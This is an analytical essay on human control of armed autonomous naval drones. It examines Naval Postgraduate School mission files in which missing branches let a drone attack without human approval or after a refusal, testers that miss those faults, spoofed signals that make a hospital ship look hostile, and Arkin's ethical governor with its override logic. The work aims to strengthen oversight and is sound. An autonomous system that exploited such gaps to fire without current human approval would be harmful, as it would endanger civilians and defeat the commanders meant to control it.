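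There is a good case for allowing automatic counterattack when pirates start shooting at a merchant crew, because a request to a distant ship may take too long or get no answer. The case is weaker when the file does not define an attack. The instruction at goal 35.2 is again `MonitorTransmissions`, with the note "Contact pirates". It does not specify whether gunfire at the drone counts as an attack, or only gunfire at the merchant ship, or whether a ladder against the ship's side is enough.

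The approval also has no expiry. On the shortest route, the human checkpoint is the 16th goal and the attack is the 28th, and one goal between them has a duration of 6,000 seconds (100 minutes). If the pirates wait, the drone repeats a cycle of watching, reporting and checking for orders, which includes two more 100-minute goals. If these durations are time limits, as they appear to be in the rescue missions, each cycle could take 200 minutes or more. If the pirates wait through three cycles, the approval could be more than eleven hours old and would still allow an attack.

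The situation can change much faster than that. A boat at 25 knots covers nearly 8 kilometres in ten minutes. The pirates may leave, and fishermen or another navy's boarding team may arrive. The drone photographs "Pirate Boat 1", "Pirate Boat 2" and "Pirate Boat 3" before the commander approves the classifications, but the attack instruction does not name any boats. The approval is therefore not tied to a particular time or target.

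Some events cancel the approval to attack. If the pirates retreat, or the drone goes back to tracking for any other reason, it needs a new approval before it can fire. A warning shot has the same effect, because it sends the drone back to confirm its authorities. A drone that has waited all night with its approval may attack at once, but one that fired a warning shot a minute ago must first complete 16 goals, including a new approval and a full round of warnings. If the pirates respond to the warning shot by firing on the crew, the drone that fired it will be slower to help than one that had only waited.

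After an attack, the drone can attack again on the same approval. It checks whether the pirates are retreating, then whether they are attacking, but both answers to the second question lead to the same next goal. If no new orders have arrived, the drone returns to watching, and it starts another attack if "Pirates attack?" succeeds again. The description of goal 41 includes the words "Lethal force still authorized", but no step checks whether the authorization still holds.

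The fix is an expiring permission, the "permission period" on the list of controls that Brutzman and colleagues proposed. Slides from the Naval Postgraduate School in 2016 give a civilian precedent, a clearance to enter an area for a given period. In the pirate mission, it would take two new goals between "Pirates attack?" and the counterattack:

```xml
<Goal id="PSMD39.0" title="Approval still current?"
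      nextOnSuccess="PSMD40.0" nextOnFailure="PSMD39.1"
      nextOnException="PSMD35.3"/>
<Goal id="PSMD39.1" title="Renew approval"
      nextOnSuccess="PSMD40.0" nextOnFailure="PSMD35.3"
      nextOnException="PSMD35.3"/>
```

The success branch of goal 35.2 would lead to goal 39 instead of goal 40. The drone would first check whether it held an unexpired approval for these boats. If so, it could counterattack immediately. Otherwise, it would ask for a new one and, if it got no answer, keep its distance and continue to report. This is only a sketch, since each goal still needs an instruction and a time limit. Deleting the two success arrows into goal 40 would confirm that no other route led to an attack.

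Someone then has to choose how long the approval lasts. If it expires before the warnings are finished, the drone will always need a second approval, which makes the first pointless. If it lasts several hours, the scene the commander approved may no longer exist. The approval could instead last as long as the drone keeps the same boats continuously in view, which is closer to what an officer would want to know. But the drone's tracking could confuse two similar boats that cross paths in poor light. Requiring both a short time limit and continuous tracking would be safer than either alone.

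If the approval has expired and the link is down, the drone will film the boarding but do nothing to stop it, and the merchant crew will bear the consequences. A navy might reasonably allow a longer approval period when pirates have already killed hostages, or a shorter one in crowded fishing grounds. The order should state the chosen period so that an officer can see it.

### Refusals and orders to stop

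Goal 31, "Confirm Mission Authorities", has no failure branch, so under the default rule the drone goes on to identify nearby vessels whether the goal succeeds or fails. Both the table of branches generated by the Naval Postgraduate School and the runnable version of the mission show this.

Suppose an admiral has withdrawn permission to use force. The drone contacts the ship at goal 31, receives a refusal, records a failure and carries on. Some minutes later, a different officer looks at the drone's photographs and correctly confirms that they show pirates. This confirmation is the only checkpoint that can stop the drone, so it may now counterattack even though neither person made a mistake.

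One added attribute gives the refusal an effect:

```xml
<Goal id="PSMD31.0" title="Confirm Mission Authorities"
      nextOnSuccess="PSMD32.0" nextOnFailure="PSMD14.0"
      nextOnException="PSMD99.0">
```

A drone that could not confirm its authority would go back to tracking the merchant ship. The file is missing 19 failure branches. Many of these omissions are harmless, such as the one that lets the drone continue after a report fails to send. The default rule is poorly suited to any goal that involves requesting permission, because it treats a refusal as approval. A converter could supply no default for such goals.

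Goal 36 has a similar problem with orders to stop. It checks for a "task update". Success leads to the warning shot, failure leads back to watching the pirates, and an exception leads back to tracking the merchant ship. The diagram labels this part of the mission "Escalate warnings further?" and "Stand down", so Brutzman and McGhee probably intended an order to stand down to count as an exception. But software that recorded success whenever an update arrived would fire the warning shot even if the update was an order to cease fire.

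Three outcomes are enough here only if the order defines each one. Using one goal to check whether a message has arrived and another to check its instructions would be clearer. The second goal should succeed only if the message contains an explicit order to fire a warning shot, and the drone should hold fire if it cannot interpret the message.

### Goals that nothing leads to

Goal 43 is for interrupting a counterattack. Its description reads "Humans monitoring attack can interrupt or override". In the file, no other goal leads to it, so the drone never reaches it. Brutzman and McGhee include it in their diagram of the counterattack, which suggests that somebody left out a branch when converting the diagram to a file. Humans might still stop the drone with an order from outside the mission, but the step the planners designed for this doesn't work.

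Connecting goal 43 as written would make matters worse. If the goal succeeds, the drone goes back to tracking, and if it fails, the drone attacks again. The drone would therefore attack again if a commander's message did not get through. It would also skip goal 35.2, which currently has to succeed before each new attack. A safe repair would connect the end of the counterattack (41.5) to goal 43 and change goal 43's failure branch from the attack (41) to watching the pirates (35). The drone would then have to find that the pirates were still attacking, and have current approval, before it fired again.

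No path leads to the low-fuel goals either, the same fault as in Lifeboat Tracking. The drone can reach the low-ammunition goal (42), but only through an exception at "Pirates attacking?" (41.2). If it runs out of ammunition during the attack itself and reports an exception there, it flies home and leaves the merchant ship.

The mission also has no successful way to end. When the pirates retreat, the drone resumes tracking. At goal 90 it checks whether another vessel or aircraft has relieved it, but it returns to tracking whether the answer is yes or no. From the goals it can reach, the only routes home are through an exception or a failure to launch, reach the area or obtain guidance, so a drone that had saved the ship and been relieved would still have to report a problem before it could leave.

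### Authority in the descriptions

These are the instructions for the warning shot and the attack, in that order:

```xml
<Attack title="Attack pirate boats" description="Use of Lethal Force is authorized"/>
<Attack title="Attack pirate boats" description="Use of Lethal Force is authorized"/>
```

The instruction for a warning shot, a signal that should hurt nobody, is identical to the one for fire meant "to disable or kill". Only the titles and descriptions of the surrounding goals differ. An officer would see the difference immediately, but a machine that executed only the instruction would do the same thing in both cases. Under the U.S. Navy's interpretation, a warning shot is not a use of force, so the machine would miss one of the most important distinctions in the rules of engagement.

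The authority to use lethal force is also in a description, as a sentence that stays in the file from launch onward, whether or not anyone has approved an attack. Other important details depend on descriptions too. Vehicle number 102 is a lifeboat in some goals, the merchant ship in others and the recovery ship at the end, so a drone that relied on the number could keep station on the wrong vessel.

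When the mission is converted to the ontology, the Naval Postgraduate School's version keeps each goal's branches, phase and comment but drops its instruction. It also has no constraint objects. A query can therefore find the goals that use force only by searching the comments for words such as "Attack", and it cannot check whether any of them requires approval. Searching by phase would miss the warning shot, which belongs to "Hostilities Imminent", not "Counter Attack".

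The ontology already has a relation between a goal and a constraint that limits it, which can hold the missing information. The converter would have to keep each goal's instruction, and planners would have to record the approval as a constraint with a named authority, a list of boats and an expiry time. The warning shot would need its own instruction that specifies a safe place for the round to land. Software could then find every goal that involves firing a weapon, run the branch-removal test on each, and repeat this whenever someone edited the file.

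## A hospital ship made to look like an attacker

In the Naval Postgraduate School's hardest mission, the opponent's plan is to fool the drones, which the pirates never try to do. A swarm of armed drones is guarding ships in port, and terrorists use false electromagnetic signals to make a hospital ship seem hostile, hoping the swarm will attack it.

Brutzman and colleagues use the scenario to compare a defence that attacks automatically when it detects a threat signal with one that identifies the contact and asks a human for permission before attacking. They expect the automatic defence to hit the hospital ship, and they think the navy would then probably stand down all its unmanned systems. An enemy might value the stand-down more than the damage to the ship.

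### Two opposite disguises

In the scenario Brutzman and colleagues describe, a false flag makes a harmless ship look like an attacker. They cite the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in 2000 as a precedent, but that was the more usual kind of false flag, in which an attacker looks harmless. The bombers hid their explosives in a small boat.

The two tricks exploit opposite mistakes. A rule that makes a drone slower to fire protects the hospital ship but also gives a disguised attacker more time. A navy doesn't know which trick an enemy will choose, so it needs one set of orders that works against both.

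The law also treats the tricks differently. Killing or injuring an enemy by pretending to have legal protection, for instance by sailing under a false red cross, is perfidy, which the law of armed conflict forbids. The terrorists in the scenario instead hide a hospital ship's protected status, which would be unlawful for the simpler reason that they are deliberately causing an attack on the ship.

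### What protects a hospital ship

Under the Second Geneva Convention of 1949, the parties to a conflict may not attack or capture a military hospital ship. The ship's only purpose must be to help the wounded, sick and shipwrecked, whatever their nationality. Its government must give the other parties its name and description, including its tonnage, length and number of masts and funnels, at least ten days before using it. The hull is white, with large dark red crosses or another recognised emblem. An enemy may stop and search the ship.

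A hospital ship can lose its protection only if someone uses it to harm the enemy, for example by carrying ammunition or passing on intelligence. Even then, the other side must first give a warning, with a reasonable deadline where appropriate, and may act only if the crew ignores the warning. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an influential restatement of the law of naval warfare, permits an attack only as a last resort, when the ship cannot be diverted or captured.

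A hospital ship keeps its protection even if it carries navigation and communication equipment, or small arms for keeping order or defending the patients. A suspicious signal from the ship is much weaker evidence of an attack than gunfire, and would justify a radio call, a search or a warning. If the ship really opened fire, its target could defend itself without first giving it a deadline to stop.

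Neither of the two defences includes a warning, although the law specifically requires one before an attack on a hospital ship that has broken the rules. The pirate mission has several goals for warning armed criminals, but the hospital-ship mission has none. Even if the commander of the constrained swarm were right to suspect the ship, approving the attack would skip the required warning.

War crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness, so Brutzman and colleagues oversimplify when they call a mistaken attack on friendly or neutral shipping a war crime. A navy that hit its own hospital ship by accident would normally treat it as friendly fire. But a commander who knew that a swarm could not tell a hospital ship from an attacker, and activated it beside one anyway, would struggle to show that the attack was an honest mistake.

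### Two ways to respond to a signal

The automatic defence follows a sense-decide-act loop, the classic control cycle for robots, in which a sensor reading leads straight to a decision. The constrained defence follows the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed to describe decisions in combat. The extra step, "orient", involves working out what an observation means. In the school's version, the vehicle applies its rules of engagement and classifies every relevant contact during this step, and a human authorises any lethal force during "decide".

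Brutzman and McGhee drew both defences with numbered goals. This table compares them with the constrained mission as its file defines it:

| Step | Reflex | Constrained, as drawn | Constrained, in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the signal strength that triggers a response | 11 | 21 | 21 |
| Activate the swarm | 12 | 22 | 22 |
| Receive a signal above the threshold | 13 | 23 | 23 |
| Move to the threat | 14 | 24 | 24 |
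| Classify the contact (IFFNU) | None | 25 | Never reached |
| Ask a human to confirm the counterattack | None | 26 | Never reached |
| Attack | 17 | 27, if approved | 27 |
| Call off the attack and fall back | None | 36, if refused | Never reached |
| Search for intruders | None | 37 | Never reached |

The reflex defence fails because it tests only the strength of a signal, and the terrorists can make their signal as strong as they need to. Raising the threshold would filter out weak or distant transmissions, but it would not identify the sender of a strong one.

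Classification helps only if it uses evidence that the terrorists cannot fake in the same way. Brutzman and colleagues say that it should include "correlation", presumably a comparison of the signal with other information about the contact. In port, the harbour authorities know where the hospital ship is moored, cameras can show its red crosses, and an officer can call its bridge. If the drone sent the commander only its own reading of the false signal, the commander could make the same mistake as the drone.

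### The branch that skips the human

Brutzman (2020), in *HospitalShipEmDecoy3.Defender.EthicalControlOODA.xml*, wrote the constrained defence as ten goals. According to the file's description, its constraints "prevent automatic erroneous counterattack". This is the fourth goal, with some details left out:

```xml
<Goal id="HSEMD.OODA.24" title="Move to Threat" phase="Orient"
      nextOnSuccess="HSEMD.OODA.27"
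      nextOnException="HSEMD.OODA.99.0">
```

Goal 24 should lead to classification (25), but its success branch leads to the attack (27). It has no failure branch, so under the default rule, failure also leads to the attack. In a version of the mission that the Naval Postgraduate School converted into the programming language Prolog, both outcomes lead to the attack too.

No goal leads to classification, and the human checkpoint comes only after classification, so the drone can't reach either step. It also can't reach the refusal or the search for intruders. Every path to the attack therefore bypasses the human. From launch to attack, the drone follows the same steps as in the reflex mission, and only an exception along the way will stop it.

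This is clearly a mistake. Most likely, someone copied the reflex mission, added ten to each goal number and forgot to redirect goal 24. As with the pirate mission, the mistake put nobody at risk, but the file was meant to show how constraints prevent an automatic counterattack and instead contains an order for one.

The order to move, "Move to Threat", lists two vehicles, "This robot" and "Hospital Ship". The entry for the opponent's ship is commented out, so software ignores it. The attack instruction doesn't specify a target. Its description is "Terrorist boat stopped, sunk", but the order last sent the drone to the hospital ship.

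The mistake was still present in a Naval Postgraduate School build log from September 2021 or later, where the converted mission had the direct branch to the attack. In June 2022, *corrected mission sequence, see diagnostic analysis in teams chat* (Brutzman, 2022) fixed four branches in Sailor Overboard, including one that sent a drone to look for the sailor after the drone had failed to launch, but it did not change the hospital-ship file.

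### Ninety-three paths and no loops

The Naval Postgraduate School's exhaustive tester ran 93 paths through each defence and found no infinite loops in either, according to the school's log. The tester looks for loops, not for attacks on the wrong ship, so it passed both the mission designed to end with an attack on a hospital ship and the mission that was supposed to prevent the attack but didn't.

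The matching totals suggest an error, because the constrained version should have many more paths. The tester tries three outcomes (success, failure and exception) at every goal, including the last, so there are 3 paths from the final goal and 9 from the attack. From goal 24 there are 21, because success and failure each lead to the 9 attack paths and an exception leads to the 3 final ones. The same calculation gives 45 paths from goal 23 and 93 from goal 22. If goal 24 led to classification, as in the diagram, the total from goal 22 would be 573.

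The count starts at goal 22 because of a flaw in the tester. In the Naval Postgraduate School's source code, the program stops once it has tried everything that can follow a success at the first goal. It never tries a failure or an exception there, in any mission, so its "exhaustive" tests are slightly incomplete. In this mission, the untested cases include no new route to the attack, but the tests miss that the swarm is activated even if the attempt to set its threshold fails.

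Of the 93 paths, 72 include the attack. In the other 21, an exception such as a breakdown prevents it, and none includes a question to a human.

In half of the 72 attack paths, the drone has also recorded a failure at goal 23, "Threat Signals Received". That failure most naturally means that no threat signal arrived. The goal has no failure branch, so the drone moves to the "threat" and attacks anyway. Real software might keep listening and never report a failure, but the order doesn't require this.

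The natural fix is to repeat goal 23 when it fails, so that the drone keeps listening. The tester would then report an infinite loop, so someone who judged the mission by whether it contains loops would prefer the version that attacks without a signal.

A different check, which followed every arrow from the first goal, would have caught the main mistake by showing that goals 25, 26, 36 and 37 were unreachable. A comment in the tester's source code describes this check as "HIGHLY recommended", because an unreachable step is probably a mistake, but nobody had written the check. The conversion software did print a warning that it was setting the missing failure branch of goal 24 to the attack, but this was one of six warnings for that mission, and most of the others were harmless.

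The goals' phase labels could help too. Goal 24 belongs to "Orient" and goal 27 to "Act", so the drone skips "Decide". The ontology keeps these labels, so a query could flag any order that goes directly from "Orient" to "Act".

Changing 27 to 25 in goal 24's success branch is enough to repair the file. The missing failure branch would then default to classification too. With that change, deleting the success arrow from the human checkpoint would leave no route to the attack, so the mission would pass the same test as the pirate mission.

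### If the commander does not answer

Suppose someone has made this repair and the drone reaches the human checkpoint. Like the pirate mission's checkpoint, this one has no time limit and no rule for what to do if the human doesn't respond. The drone could then plausibly do one of three things: wait indefinitely; record a failure, fall back and search for intruders; or record an exception and go home, leaving the port with one fewer defender.

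None of these ends in an attack, which is the right default when the contact may be a hospital ship. Falling back and searching seems the best of the three because the drone remains useful. A planner could guarantee that result by adding a short time limit and counting silence as failure.

The checkpoint might not prevent an attack, because it uses the same instruction as the pirate mission's checkpoint, `MonitorTransmissions`. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) gives a definition of this instruction as searching for, locating, recording and analysing electromagnetic emissions. Goal 23 also uses it to listen for threats. A machine that followed the definition would listen for signals again when it was supposed to ask for permission. If it picked up the same false signal and recorded a success, it would attack.

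Classification has a similar problem. Its instruction is `SampleEnvironment`, which the same list defines as collecting samples to test for chemical, biological or nuclear hazards. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that this is an awkward fit for identifying vessels. A drone that followed it literally could test the harbour water without identifying which ship was sending the signal.

The branch after a refusal is also incomplete. The drone searches for a "Terrorist Boat" for up to 100 minutes, then proceeds to recovery whether the search succeeds, fails or ends in an exception. If it finds the boat, it should instead report it, keep it in view and return to classification, so that the commander could authorise an attack on the right target.

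### Does restraint speed up the defence?

Brutzman and colleagues write that human confirmation "accelerates defense of the force", and Brutzman and McGhee make the same claim in a caption. They argue that this should happen but do not measure it. Their comparisons of the two defences give no response time for either one. The constrained mission's file gives a duration only for the search, and the tester counts paths without timing them.

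This seems very unlikely to be true for a genuine attack, because the constrained defence must complete every step of the reflex defence, and also classify the contact and talk to a human, before it can fire.

The claim is more plausible when the alarm is false. A swarm attacking a hospital ship is not looking for the terrorists, and the harbour will soon be full of smoke and survivors. If the human refuses permission to attack, the constrained swarm can start searching for the terrorists immediately. Whether the defence is faster overall depends on how often alarms are false, how long the human takes to decide, and how much damage a real attacker can do in the meantime.

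Whether a human check is worthwhile depends on how often alarms are false and how much the delay helps a real attacker. Suppose that losing either ship would be equally bad, that the reflex swarm always sinks the hospital ship after a false alarm, and that the human always prevents this. If waiting for the human raises a real attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points, the check is worthwhile when more than one alarm in eleven is false. If waiting raises it by fifty points, more than one alarm in three must be false. These numbers are invented, but a navy could estimate real ones from exercises.

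The mission could be faster with a human still deciding whether to attack. In the diagram, "All defense forces alerted" comes at goal 37, after the commander has refused the attack. An alert hurts nobody and needs no permission, so it could go out at goal 23, as soon as the signal arrives. Crews could start looking for intruders while the commander decides.

### When the enemy exploits the delay

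One objection is that requiring human approval replaces one predictable weakness with another, because an enemy who knows that the swarm waits for a human can exploit this. A real attacker could strike during the wait. Repeated false alarms could tire the commander, who might then approve or refuse everything, and jamming could block the commander's answer.

The objection is sound, and it undermines any fixed estimate of how often alarms are false. If the swarm attacks automatically, an enemy has reason to send more false signals, because they can easily make it hit the wrong ship. If the swarm always waits, the enemy has more reason to launch a fast, real attack.

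The swarm does not have to wait for approval in every case. A commander could authorise in advance an immediate counterattack on, say, a fast boat that has opened fire and is heading for a warship, but require live approval for any attack near the hospital ship. The swarm would then wait only where a mistake would be worst, and an enemy who attacked elsewhere would gain nothing from the delay.

This rule is also fairly easy to encode. The navy knows where its own hospital ship is moored, so a planner can draw a safe zone around it and have the drone check whether its target is inside. False signals from the ship would not change the zone. The drone would need reliable positions for itself and its target, and someone would have to update the zone whenever the ship moved.

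A real attacker could still shelter its boat beside the hospital ship, knowing that the swarm would hesitate to fire there. The swarm could follow the boat, warn it and move between it and the other ships while the commander looked at the pictures. If the commander did not answer, the swarm would have to let the boat stay. This rule puts the warships in some danger to protect the patients, and the commander should accept that danger before activating the swarm.

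## Arkin's ethical governor, which vetoes individual shots

A separate program that checked each shot just before the weapon fired would make the wrong branch in the hospital-ship file less dangerous. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed such a program and called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM.

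*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype for a simulated aerial drone. The governor sits between the software that chooses the drone's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It never proposes a shot itself. When the software proposes a lethal action, the governor either lets it through or replaces it with no action, and reports which constraint was responsible.

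### One reason to fire and none against

The governor has to stop any lethal action by the drone that violates a constraint. It does not check nonlethal actions, so someone has to decide whether a warning shot counts as lethal.

The constraints are of two kinds. A prohibition describes a situation in which the drone must not fire, and an obligation describes a target that its orders require it to attack, such as an enemy convoy. In outline, the rule is:

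```text
may fire = a human has authorised the mission
       AND certainty about the target is high enough
       AND no prohibition applies
       AND at least one obligation applies
       AND an acceptable weapon and firing position exist
```

Prohibitions based on the law of armed conflict stay in the governor's memory from mission to mission, and changing them takes two people. The rules of engagement for each mission go into a separate store. Each constraint has a plain-English description and a logical formula. For example, the ban on attacking cultural property becomes `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`, and the governor blocks the shot if both parts are true. As in the pirate mission, the machine uses only the formula, so somebody has to check that it matches the description people read.

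Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that legal permission to kill is not a sufficient reason to do it, and that the mission must also call for it. They therefore require an obligation, which gives the governor a safe default because a drone with no obligations in its memory cannot fire. A forgotten branch in the pirate mission can turn a refusal into an approval, whereas a forgotten obligation in the governor only makes the drone hold fire. A forgotten prohibition is still dangerous. If nobody enters the rule about hospital ships, the governor will treat one like any other vessel.

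Obligations to fire fit awkwardly with real rules of engagement, which mostly permit force without requiring it. An officer who may fire on a boat can give it another minute to turn away. Under Arkin's rule, the drone has to fire once the conditions are met, unless an operator stops it.

Arkin and colleagues also say that a robot should put civilian lives above its own survival, and that protecting itself never excuses civilian deaths. It may still defend people on its own side. This would partly settle whether a USV with nobody aboard should defend itself as a naval unit would. If the USV could survive only by endangering a fishing crew, the navy would have to accept losing it.

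### Choosing a weapon

Before allowing a shot, the governor looks for a proportionate way to take it. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every firing position that would work. It discards positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest estimated "carnage", meaning casualties and damage to buildings. If the carnage is too high for the target's importance, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the drone does not fire.

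The limit comes from a table:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin and colleagues describe these values as purely hypothetical. For a real table, someone would have to decide in advance how much civilian harm each class of target could justify. The governor would then apply that judgement to a situation that person had never seen.

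The governor tries weapons in order and accepts the first that keeps the damage below the limit, without checking whether a smaller one would hurt fewer people. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, including in their choice of weapon, so a program that compared all the acceptable weapons would follow the law more closely.

### A funeral and a taxi

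In the two published simulations, the drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. Its controller proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so the governor had attacks to veto.

In the first simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where its orders allowed attacks. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the shot. The scenario was based on a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

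In the second scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected bomb positions that would have damaged either building. It found a position that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi, and it approved the attack.

The order of the search matters, as the invented weapon data show. A GBU-12 had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy but could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire had a 20% chance but could hurt civilians only within 20 feet. If the missiles' chances were independent, firing all four would have had about a 59% chance of success, with much less danger to the taxi. A commander might reasonably choose either the bomb or the missiles, but the governor stopped its search at the bomb.

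The simulations show that the governor's logic works when its information is correct. In both, the drone had already identified the enemy with confidence and had the locations of the protected places. Arkin and colleagues call accurate identification a "major assumption" of their research, and they expect it to become possible eventually.

### Overrides and signatures

The governor's decision sets a variable called Permission-To-Fire, which a human can reverse:

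| Governor's decision | Human override? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon stays locked |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon locks |

Two authorised people must each send a separate message from outside the vehicle to unlock a weapon that the governor has locked. The operator first has to acknowledge each constraint that the shot would break, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One operator can lock the weapon without giving an explanation. Arkin and colleagues suggest that designers might omit the override that unlocks a weapon, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

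The table describes an "exclusive or": an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. This is dangerous if the governor's decision changes while the override is in place. Suppose the governor permits a shot, an operator overrides it to stop the drone, and the target then moves beside a hospital. The governor now forbids the shot, the override reverses that decision too, and the weapon unlocks. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software applied it again at that moment. Separate signals would be safer:

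```text
may fire = (governor permits OR two people have authorised it)
       AND NOT operator has ordered a stop
```

A second program, the responsibility advisor, records who accepted the rules before launch. It checks the operator's identity and training, then displays the mission's obligations one at a time for the operator to accept. It also displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator was trained. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission. The advisor is partly a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by a fully autonomous robot. Arkin and colleagues would also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code.

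Arkin's team tested the advisor with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user in two missions, the funeral and one taken from a video in which a helicopter crew is told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right rules in both, but the test could not show whether people who read them make better decisions. Operators may stop reading the rules after accepting the same twenty every morning for a month.

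### What a veto catches and what it misses

The governor examines one shot at a time, whereas the Naval Postgraduate School's method examines the whole order before launch. They catch different faults:

| Fault | Check before launch | Veto before each shot |
|---|---|---|
| A branch skips human approval | Can find it by following every branch | Blocks the shot only if a constraint requires approval |
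| An approval has expired | Can confirm that the order includes an expiry check | Can block the shot if a constraint sets a time limit |
| The target moves beside a hospital | Cannot foresee it | Can block the shot if the positions are right |
| Nothing leads to the step for interrupting an attack | Can find it | Misses it |
| A minor fault sends the drone home while pirates attack | Can find it | Misses it |
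| The drone mistakes a fishing boat for a pirate boat | Misses it | Usually misses it |

In their 2013 paper, Brutzman and colleagues presented their approach as a practical alternative to Arkin's, which they said would need forms of artificial intelligence that had not yet been developed and a robotic equivalent of guilt. The guilt is only a score, kept by the ethical adaptor, a separate component from the governor. *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of lecture slides by Briggs (2010), explains that the adaptor raises the score after events such as civilian deaths. When the score passes a maximum, the drone can no longer use lethal force.

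The governor needs only ordinary logic, and Brutzman and colleagues also wanted vehicles to answer yes-or-no questions about constraints during a mission. The two designs would work well together because a check before launch could confirm that the pirate mission always includes a request for approval, and a governor could confirm at the moment of firing that the approval was current and covered the targeted boat.

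### Proving that a program follows its rules

A governor is itself a program and may contain mistakes. Model checking can find them by using software to explore every possible run of the program and see whether a stated property always holds. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, applied model checking to a program that makes decisions for a civilian unmanned aircraft.

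Unlike Arkin's governor, their program can break an ethical rule when every alternative is worse. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Turning left may damage the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right may damage the aircraft and hit a member of staff, and continuing straight on may hit another aircraft with people aboard. The program ranks these harms from 1, for damage to its own aircraft, to 4, for hitting the other aircraft, and chooses the plan whose worst harm has the lowest rank, which is to turn left.

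One weakness of Arkin's design is that it always treats doing nothing as acceptable. The governor would allow a drone to hold fire while pirates shot a merchant crew, whereas a program that ranked every option would have to count the crew's deaths against waiting. But such a program might also fire in cases where Arkin's would not, so a navy might prefer the veto for weapons and use ranking to choose among warnings, manoeuvres and calls for help.

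Dennis and colleagues verified that their program behaved unethically only when it had no more ethical option. This proves that the program follows its ranking, but the ranking could be wrong. In their paper's program listing, the four ranks for the brake failure are reversed, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting the other aircraft. This is probably a slip, but a program that used those numbers with the paper's rule for comparing plans would continue straight towards the other aircraft. It could still pass the verification, because it would have chosen the most ethical option according to its ranking.

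Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a mistake that was harder to see. They had programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. If a fire broke out at night, the home was supposed to turn on the lights so that people could see to leave. The programmers had given lighting a value of -1, because it uses electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. The program therefore treated the lighting as a bad effect used to achieve a good one, and ruled out the evacuation.

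Each of the home's rules looked sensible, so Dennis and Fisher argue that approval from the people affected is not enough. The same objection applies to an officer who approves a mission order after reading it, or an operator who accepts obligations one by one. Dennis and Fisher suggest also testing important scenarios, such as whether the home always evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day. A navy could test that a drone never fires into the zone around a hospital ship, whatever else the drone's sensors detect.

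A newer paper, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), recommends model checking the code that a robot will actually run, which is done beforehand and so does not slow the robot down. For example, one could check that the robot will eventually believe it has reached its destination. The equivalent for an armed drone would be that it never fires unless it believes the boat is hostile. A drone could pass this check and still sink fishing boats that it wrongly believed were hostile.

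### When the label is wrong

In the earlier illustration, one small boat in 100 carried pirates, and most of the flagged boats were harmless. A better classifier would have the same problem if hostile boats were rarer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one contact in 200 is hostile, and that the classifier flags 99% of hostile contacts and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 20,000 contacts, it will flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 398 of the 19,900 harmless ones, so only about 20% of its alarms will be real.

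The same classifier would do much better in a battle and much worse in a quiet shipping lane:

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 | 72% |
| 1 in 200 | 20% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2% |

If one contact in 200 is hostile, 95% of alarms will be real only if the classifier flags no more than about one harmless contact in 3,800, instead of one in 50.

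Arkin's governor compares the drone's certainty about a target with a threshold that planners set for each mission. This helps only if the certainty is calculated using how rare hostile boats are. Otherwise, the drone might report 99% certainty that a boat is hostile when the chance is only 20%. Planners could raise the threshold in fishing grounds, but they would need a reasonable estimate of how many hostile boats to expect, and an enemy can change that number quickly.

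The governor's other three tests offer little protection against a wrong label, because they all use that label. If the drone classifies a fishing boat as hostile, the obligation to attack hostile boats applies, and no prohibition does unless the boat is near a protected place. The proportionality step then counts the fishermen as combatants, so it finds no civilian harm and allows the shot even at the lowest level of military necessity.

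Better ship recognition would solve only part of this problem. Software might learn to tell a frigate from a ferry, but pirates and fishermen can use identical boats, so it would also have to identify what the people aboard are doing. Accuracy measured on clear daytime photographs, with equal numbers of warships and fishing boats, is also a poor guide to how many alarms will be real at dusk in a crowded strait. A navy would need the rates of missed threats and false alarms for the waters, ranges and weather in which it planned to use the drone, and for boats whose crews were trying to deceive the drone.

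### Can a program make a legal judgement?

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of the field, argues that distinction and proportionality are very hard to turn into constraints, and that no known governor could work out whether a response was proportionate. Arkin's governor does produce an answer, but only because people have already supplied the value of the target and the acceptable level of harm, which are the parts of proportionality that call for judgement. The governor calculates the geometry, such as whether a blast would reach a hospital, and a computer may well do that better than a tired officer.

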